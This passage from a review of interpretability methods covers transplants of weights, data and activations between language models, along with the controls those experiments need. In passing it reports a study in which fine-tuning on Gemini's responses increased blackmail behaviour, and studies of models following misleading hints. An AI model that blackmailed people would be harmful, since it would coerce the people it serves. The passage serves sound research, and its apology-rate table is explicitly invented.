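- The formula may not match the training run. The most important case is a formula for plain gradient descent applied to a model trained with AdamW.
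- The formula treats the effect of each update as linear, which is only approximately true.
- Rounding and other hardware effects make even identical runs differ slightly. These errors were small.

To correct the mismatch, Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows a change through m and v as well as through the weights. These are some of the rank correlations with retraining:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
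|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting tested, which is further evidence that the optimizer state carries part of an example's effect. But a correlation of 0.28 is too low to identify individual examples with any confidence.

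Most of the remaining error comes from treating updates as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step is larger, and with the number of updates after the example, because the errors accumulate. Path scores are therefore least reliable for the early examples that final-checkpoint scores are most likely to miss. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so a researcher could at least set aside the scores with large estimated errors.

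### Moving a mature attention head into an early model

A component can also reverse its role during training. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia on sentences like this. They counted an answer as correct if the name mentioned once was more probable than the name mentioned twice, so guessing would be right half the time.

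The 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later became almost perfect. Its general loss on text fell steadily between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the dip would not have shown in an ordinary training curve. The dip also occurred in nine other runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, where the average low point was 27.7%.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's activations at the second mention of the repeated name with those from a sentence without a repetition. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the score of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, before the model converts scores into probabilities:

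| Checkpoint | Unchanged | With activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | 0.200 |
| End of training | 3.790 | −0.333 |

The same ablation repairs the early model but breaks the mature one. At both checkpoints, replacing the activations with random vectors of the same size had almost the same effect as ablating them, so the effect comes from removing the original activations.

The researchers attribute this to two abilities that develop at different times. At the low point, some attention heads already copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repetition, the logit difference rose by 0.804. Changing the name that the heads read at the first mention also changed which name they promoted. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was barely active at the low point, with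 less than 1% of its attention on the second mention, but this rose to 85% a thousand steps later.

The researchers then took the suppressing head's weights from the end of training and put them into the same head at the early checkpoint. They also ran the corresponding ablation, replacing the head's output in the mature model with its average. The last two columns give each change as a share of the gap between the early and mature models:

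| Model | Early | Early with mature head | Mature | Gained by transplant | Lost by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35% | 59% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 68% | 46% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 41% | 42% |

One head is enough to give all three early models a preference for the correct name, but not to make them as good as the mature ones. The transplant and the ablation give different estimates of its importance in the two smaller models, because the early model lacks other heads that later promote the correct name, and the mature model has parts that can compensate for a missing suppressor. At 410M, adding eight of the heads that promote the correct name raised recovery from 68% to 88%.

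As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight random heads at once, which recovered between −5% and 11% of the gap. They also multiplied the early head's output by up to 16, and accuracy stayed below 50%, so the head was not simply producing the right output too weakly. This second test doesn't fully address the concern about large weights from Yu and Guth's experiment, because multiplying a head's output leaves its attention unchanged, while larger weights can sharpen it. Rescaling the mature weights to their early norms before the transplant would be a better test.

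The detailed account applies to three small models and one kind of sentence. In OLMo-1B, replacing the activations at the second mention also helped early and hurt later, but the early improvement was only 0.045. It is also unclear why copying develops before suppression. The training data could favour that order, or suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress.

### When to measure

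An experimenter who expects training to continue should test a transplant or an ablation at three points:

| Measurement | What to keep the same | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut, before any update | prompts and scoring | effects that the current weights already produce |
| After further training | batches and their order, learning rates and random choices, for the hybrid and its control | effects that pass through the optimizer state or through later learning |
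| After several different continuations | the same, within each continuation | effects whose size or sign depends on later training |

If an effect is absent at the cut but appears later, the optimizer state may have carried it, or the weights may already have differed in ways that the test at the cut did not detect. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can continue training one hybrid that has only the donor's weights and another that has only the donor's optimizer state. If the real pipeline restarts the optimizer at the cut, the experiment should too.

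The further training must last long enough for the stored gradients to take effect, which means a few dozen updates with a decay of 0.9. The effect on behaviour can take longer to settle. In Xu's engineered continuations of Llama-3.2-1B, the gaps between the effects roughly doubled between 8 and 16 updates. Measuring at several intervals would show whether the effect has levelled off.

The continuations should at least use different data orders, and preferably also different datasets that a developer might use next. Each continuation needs its own control, as in Xu's experiments. The experimenter should report the effect on every continuation as well as the average, because effects of +0.6 and −0.6 average to zero, the same as if the transplant had done nothing.

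## When does moving a behaviour prove its cause?

Even if a transplant works and the behaviour persists through several continuations of training, the transplanted ingredient may not be its cause. Joshi and colleagues examine this problem for activation patching, but their argument applies just as well to transplants of data and weights.

They distinguish the average effect of an intervention from a *counterfactual*, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose that patching a set of components S makes a model refuse more often. This shows that changing S in this way is sufficient to raise the refusal rate on the tested prompts. A researcher who then calls S "the refusal mechanism" makes two further claims:

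| Claim | What the patch leaves open | Further experiment |
|---|---|---|
| S is necessary | The model might have refused without S. | Ablate S on a prompt that the model refuses, and check whether it still refuses. The researcher must specify what replaces S and what stays fixed. |
| S is unique | Other components might also produce refusals. | List the alternative pathways and rule out each one. |

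The test for necessity is easy to run on activations because a model can process the same prompt twice. Running the test on training data requires another training run. Uniqueness is harder to establish because the list of alternatives may be incomplete.

Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

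### When several ingredients are sufficient

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) transplants weights from models trained to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. The researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and counted how many of the trained model's corrections each hybrid reproduced. Two blocks can each reproduce most of the corrections.

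Suppose training corrects 80 of 100 answers, and transferring either of two blocks alone corrects 60. Each block then recovers 75% of the improvement, so together they appear to account for 150% of it. A hybrid model with one transferred block may also correct different answers from the trained model. If only 45 of the hybrid's 60 corrections are among the trained model's 80, it reproduces 56% of the trained model's corrections. The study therefore also reports the overlap between individual answers.

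Training data can have the same redundancy. In Google DeepMind's post on response swaps, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, nearly every selected set of Gemini's responses increased blackmail. A researcher who had tried only the roleplay prompts might have concluded that those prompts were the cause.

One remedy is to move every combination of the candidates, as *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* does with the weights and the optimizer's two moments. Three candidates give eight combinations, but ten give 1,024. A test that needs fewer runs is to move everything except the suspected cause. If the behaviour still appears, something else is also sufficient to produce it.

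### When a transplant brings out what was already there

A transplant can also work by triggering a tendency that the recipient already had. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* studies how models come to call themselves Claude, after Anthropic's assistant, when trained on Claude's answers to mundane prompts. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger in those with later pretraining cutoffs. The post suggests that later data contain more AI-generated text, so newer models have already learned to associate Claude's writing style with its name.

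If this is right, Claude's answers cause the model to use the name, but the model learned to associate the style with the name in pretraining. The transfer also has limits, since a Qwen model tuned to identify as Claude did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China.

To test whether the transferred material only triggers something the recipient had already learned, researchers can give the recipient unrelated material of the same size and form. Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the assistant behaviours they studied. Researchers can also repeat the transplant in recipients with different pretraining. If it works only in recipients that had already learned the pattern, that earlier learning is part of the cause.

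### Splitting the effect of a transplant

A transplanted ingredient may also depend on the recipient's other parts. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) separates the parts' contributions using a small language model with 6.9 million weights. One of its modules reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The modules can communicate only through a shared message.

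In one example, the model has to say where the football is. The facts in the two prompts are:

- In the recipient prompt, Jeff holds the football. Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital.
- In the donor prompt, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen.

He and Wu copy the first module's message from the donor run into the recipient run. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer should still be "room". If the message contains the finished answer, the answer should be "kitchen". If the message only identifies Bill and the second module looks him up in its own memory, the answer should be "hospital".

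The model gave this combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. An ordinary patch often cannot distinguish between the last two explanations, because the forwarded answer and the combined answer are the same word.

He and Wu then examined how the message has its effect. The second module retrieves a record from its memory with a *query*, a list of numbers that determines which record it reads. In the *restoration* test, they kept the transplanted message but gave the module its original queries. In the *installation* test, they kept the original message but inserted the queries that the transplant had produced. Together with the two unmodified runs, this gives a two-by-two design. The cells show how often the model gave the combined answer:

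| | Original queries | Queries produced by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| **Original message** | 0.4% | 97.2% (installation) |
| **Transplanted message** | 0.4% (restoration) | 97.2% |

Changing the queries adds 96.8 percentage points with either message. Changing the message adds nothing when the queries are held fixed, so almost the whole effect of the transplant passes through the queries. Restoration returned the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installation reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047.

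Two controls support this conclusion. Random changes to the queries, of the same size as the restoration, left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect in place. Installing queries from a different donor, which gave the football to a third person, produced that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, up from 2. So the output depends on the content of the queries, not just on whether they were changed.

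The queries are a step between the message and the answer, so they are not an alternative to the message as a cause. The second module's memory is just as necessary, because the message does not contain the word "hospital".

He and Wu built this model so they would know every route between its modules. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, a similar transplant raised the number of combined answers from 12 to only 71 out of 128. Restoration and installation both still succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the output.

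To test whether a trained behaviour depends on one layer, a researcher can train a recipient model on the donor's data and then restore that layer's old weights. The researcher can also copy only that layer's new weights into the recipient as it was before this training. If the first change removes the behaviour and the second reproduces it, the data produces the behaviour through its changes to that layer.

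A transplant can find a cause that ablation almost misses. He and Wu trained two more models with a second route between the modules. These models use the message, but the second route compensates when it is missing, so switching off the message lost only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers. A transplanted message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

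### Necessary components that do not transfer

The opposite can happen too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times of day. Quirke tested the heads in four ways:

1. *Necessity:* set a head's output to zero and measure how far the log probability of the right answer falls, compared with the damage on other kinds of prompt.
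2. *Decodability:* check whether a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's activations.
3. *Repair:* after the ablation, restore the head's own activations from the same prompt.
4. *Transfer:* copy the activations from, for example, an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and check whether the model now adds.

The leading head for time arithmetic in Qwen did well on the first three tests. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of prompt. Classifiers could decode task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it.

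Quirke then copied this head's activations from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats. The head had therefore carried something general about the context, not the instruction to add. Without the second test, the first would have looked like a successful transfer.

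Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that could repair at least 80% of the damage when restored on the prompt. None passed the transfer test. In five cases, the score of the donor prompt's answer fell or barely changed. In the other three, it rose, but the controls had similar effects.

A head can be necessary without determining which operation the model performs. For instance, a head that marks where the two times appear in the prompt would be needed for both addition and subtraction. Ablating it would damage the answers and restoring it would repair them, but moving it would not make the model switch from one operation to the other.

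The models may still have a transferable representation of the operation, even though the transfers failed. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the operation may depend on other components or on several heads together. In the positive controls, a known activation vector for a task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. So a transplant that is sufficient in one prompt can fail in another that has a competing instruction.

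A transplant between separately trained models can also fail because their internal coordinates differ. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, first rotated the activations of five image classifiers to match as closely as possible. They could then identify the donor of a final layer from its outputs in all 20 pairs of different networks. They stress that detecting the donor's signature does not show that it would survive a transplant or keep influencing the recipient, and they tested neither.

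### Effects of the operation itself

An experiment can also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with the ingredient. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of preparing the recipient run when looking for the layers that recall facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. One adds random noise to the representation of the name, and the other replaces the name with a similar one, such as the Colosseum.

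Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations in five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with name replacement. With noise, the middle layers stood out clearly as the place where the model recalls the fact, but with replacement they hardly did. In another task, noise made a head that normally helps the model's performance appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, though they call their evidence tentative. They recommend replacing the name instead.

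Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that even a control with random changes can be too weak. The experiments used multiple-choice questions that included a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. With this hint, three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses its representation of the hint when it later explains its choice.

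In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it changed the explanation more than intervening on a matched random direction did, in all three seeds. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which hint each question contained and fitted another direction the same way. This direction should contain no information about the hint, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so only the remaining 24% to 39% could be specific to the hint.

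A good *sham transplant* follows the same procedure as the real one, omits only the ingredient under test, and changes the recipient by a similar amount. Eftekharizadeh found that scaling two directions to the same length does not guarantee similar changes, so researchers should measure how much each one actually changes the recipient.

### Chance and selective reporting

If a researcher tries 20 ingredients that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting only the ingredients that appeared to work would be misleading even if every experiment was flawless.

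Repeating the training with different seeds reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect. If a transplant has no effect and the score is equally likely to rise or fall, the score has a 1 in 8 chance of rising in all of three seeds and a 1 in 128 chance of rising in all of seven. The main contrasts in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* had the predicted sign in all seven seeds.

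Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, for developing the methods, settling the remaining choices, and running the final test. Eftekharizadeh fixed the criteria for success before the final test and ran it only once for each method. In a fourth model, one measure met the criterion, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reports both and did not change the criterion afterwards.

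If a control fails, the experiment has not established the cause. The ingredient may still have an effect, which another measure, a larger dose or a different recipient might reveal.

### A protocol for transplants

Each of these problems has a corresponding control:

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | Repeat every training run with the same list of seeds. | The result is due to chance. |
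| Sham transplant | Apply the same procedure to the same amount of material without the ingredient. For weights, make a random change of equal norm. | The operation itself disturbs the model. |
| Random subset | Move an equal number of the donor's examples or components, chosen at random. | Any part of the donor would have the same effect. |
| Reverse transplant | Put the recipient's version of the ingredient into the donor. | The donor has other sufficient causes. |
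| Dose curve | Move a quarter, half and all of the ingredient. | The effect does not depend on the amount, or has already saturated. |
| Third donor | Move the same kind of ingredient from another model without the behaviour. | Any unfamiliar donor brings out the behaviour. |
| Fixed criteria | Decide on the score, the required effect and the exclusions before the runs. | The researcher has chosen the most favourable result. |

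Suppose that a model apologises when it has done nothing wrong. A laboratory trained it on 10,000 responses from teacher T. Another model, with the same base and prompts but responses from teacher U, rarely does this. The researchers suspect T's responses to 600 prompts in which users complain. They decide in advance that the transplant must recover at least half of the gap and each control at most 10%, with the transplant ahead of the controls in all five seeds. These are invented average results:

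| Training responses | Needless apologies |
|---|---|
| U throughout (recipient) | 4% |
| T throughout (donor) | 40% |
| U, with T's responses to the 600 complaints (transplant) | 31% |
| U, with newly sampled U responses to the complaints (sham) | 4% |
| U, with T's responses to 600 random prompts (random subset) | 7% |
| U, with responses to the complaints from teacher V, who rarely apologises (third donor) | 5% |
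| U, with T's responses to 150 complaints | 13% |
| U, with T's responses to 300 complaints | 22% |
| T, with U's responses to the complaints (reverse transplant) | 12% |
| T, with the complaints deleted | 33% |

The transplant recovers 27/36, or 75%, of the gap, and the random subset recovers 8%. If the transplant also recovers more than the controls in every seed, the researchers can conclude that T's responses to complaints are enough to produce most of the needless apologies in this recipient. The reverse transplant removes 78% of the gap, so replacing these responses would be an effective fix for the donor.

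But deleting them removes only 19%, so T's other responses must support the habit too, as Gemini's did with date confusion. The rise from 13% to 31% shows that the amount matters, but not whether T's responses teach the habit or strengthen an apologetic character that the base model already had. Repeating the transplant in a different base model would help distinguish these explanations.

Other patterns would permit other conclusions:

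| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The transplant works, but the reverse transplant does not remove the behaviour. | T's responses to complaints are sufficient in the recipient, and the donor has another source. |
| The random subset works as well as the complaints. | T's responses transfer the habit, but those to complaints have no special role. |
| The third donor works as well as T. | Something the teachers share brings out the habit. T's own tendency to apologise is not needed. |
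| The sham works as well as the transplant. | The procedure produces the effect, and the experiment gives no evidence about T. |
| The transplant fails, but the reverse transplant removes the behaviour. | T's responses to complaints may need T's other responses to have an effect, or U's responses may suppress the habit. Deleting the complaints helps to distinguish these. |
| The transplant works in only some seeds. | The experiment has not established a reliable effect. |
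| The transplant and the reverse transplant both fail. | The experiment has not established that these responses are a cause. The habit may come from many parts of the data or from the base model. |

With five seeds for each of the ten rows of results, the experiment requires 50 training runs. That is manageable with LoRA on a small model, but not with full post-training of a large one. A laboratory with less compute should keep the sham and the reverse transplant and test fewer doses.

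### Controls in the main transfer studies

The main studies moved or removed different ingredients, so not every control applies to all of them.

| Study | Ingredient | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | instruction data | exchanged the data in both directions, with three seeds and shuffled group labels |
| Google DeepMind | SFT responses | used two further teachers, random mixtures at several doses, and swaps in both directions |
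| Tang and colleagues | number sequences | trained students on neutral numbers and varied what teacher and student shared |
| Rosser and Lee | SFT examples | removed equal numbers of random examples, tested a mixture with a known cause, and added examples back |
| *Probe-Based Data Attribution* | preference pairs | compared removals of equal size chosen by other methods, and reversed the preference labels |
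| Prakash and colleagues | outputs of attention heads | used two separately fine-tuned donors |
| Nief and colleagues | weights at chosen tokens | grafted the weights everywhere except at those tokens, in four models |
| Yu and Guth | weights of whole layers | rescaled the copied weights to their original norm |
| *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* | weights and optimizer state | moved every combination of the three parts, with several seeds and a second model family |
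| Dahiya and Blondin | weights of one attention head | transplanted eight random heads and ablated the head in the mature model |
| He and Wu | message between modules | used noise of equal size and a second donor, and fixed the measures in advance |
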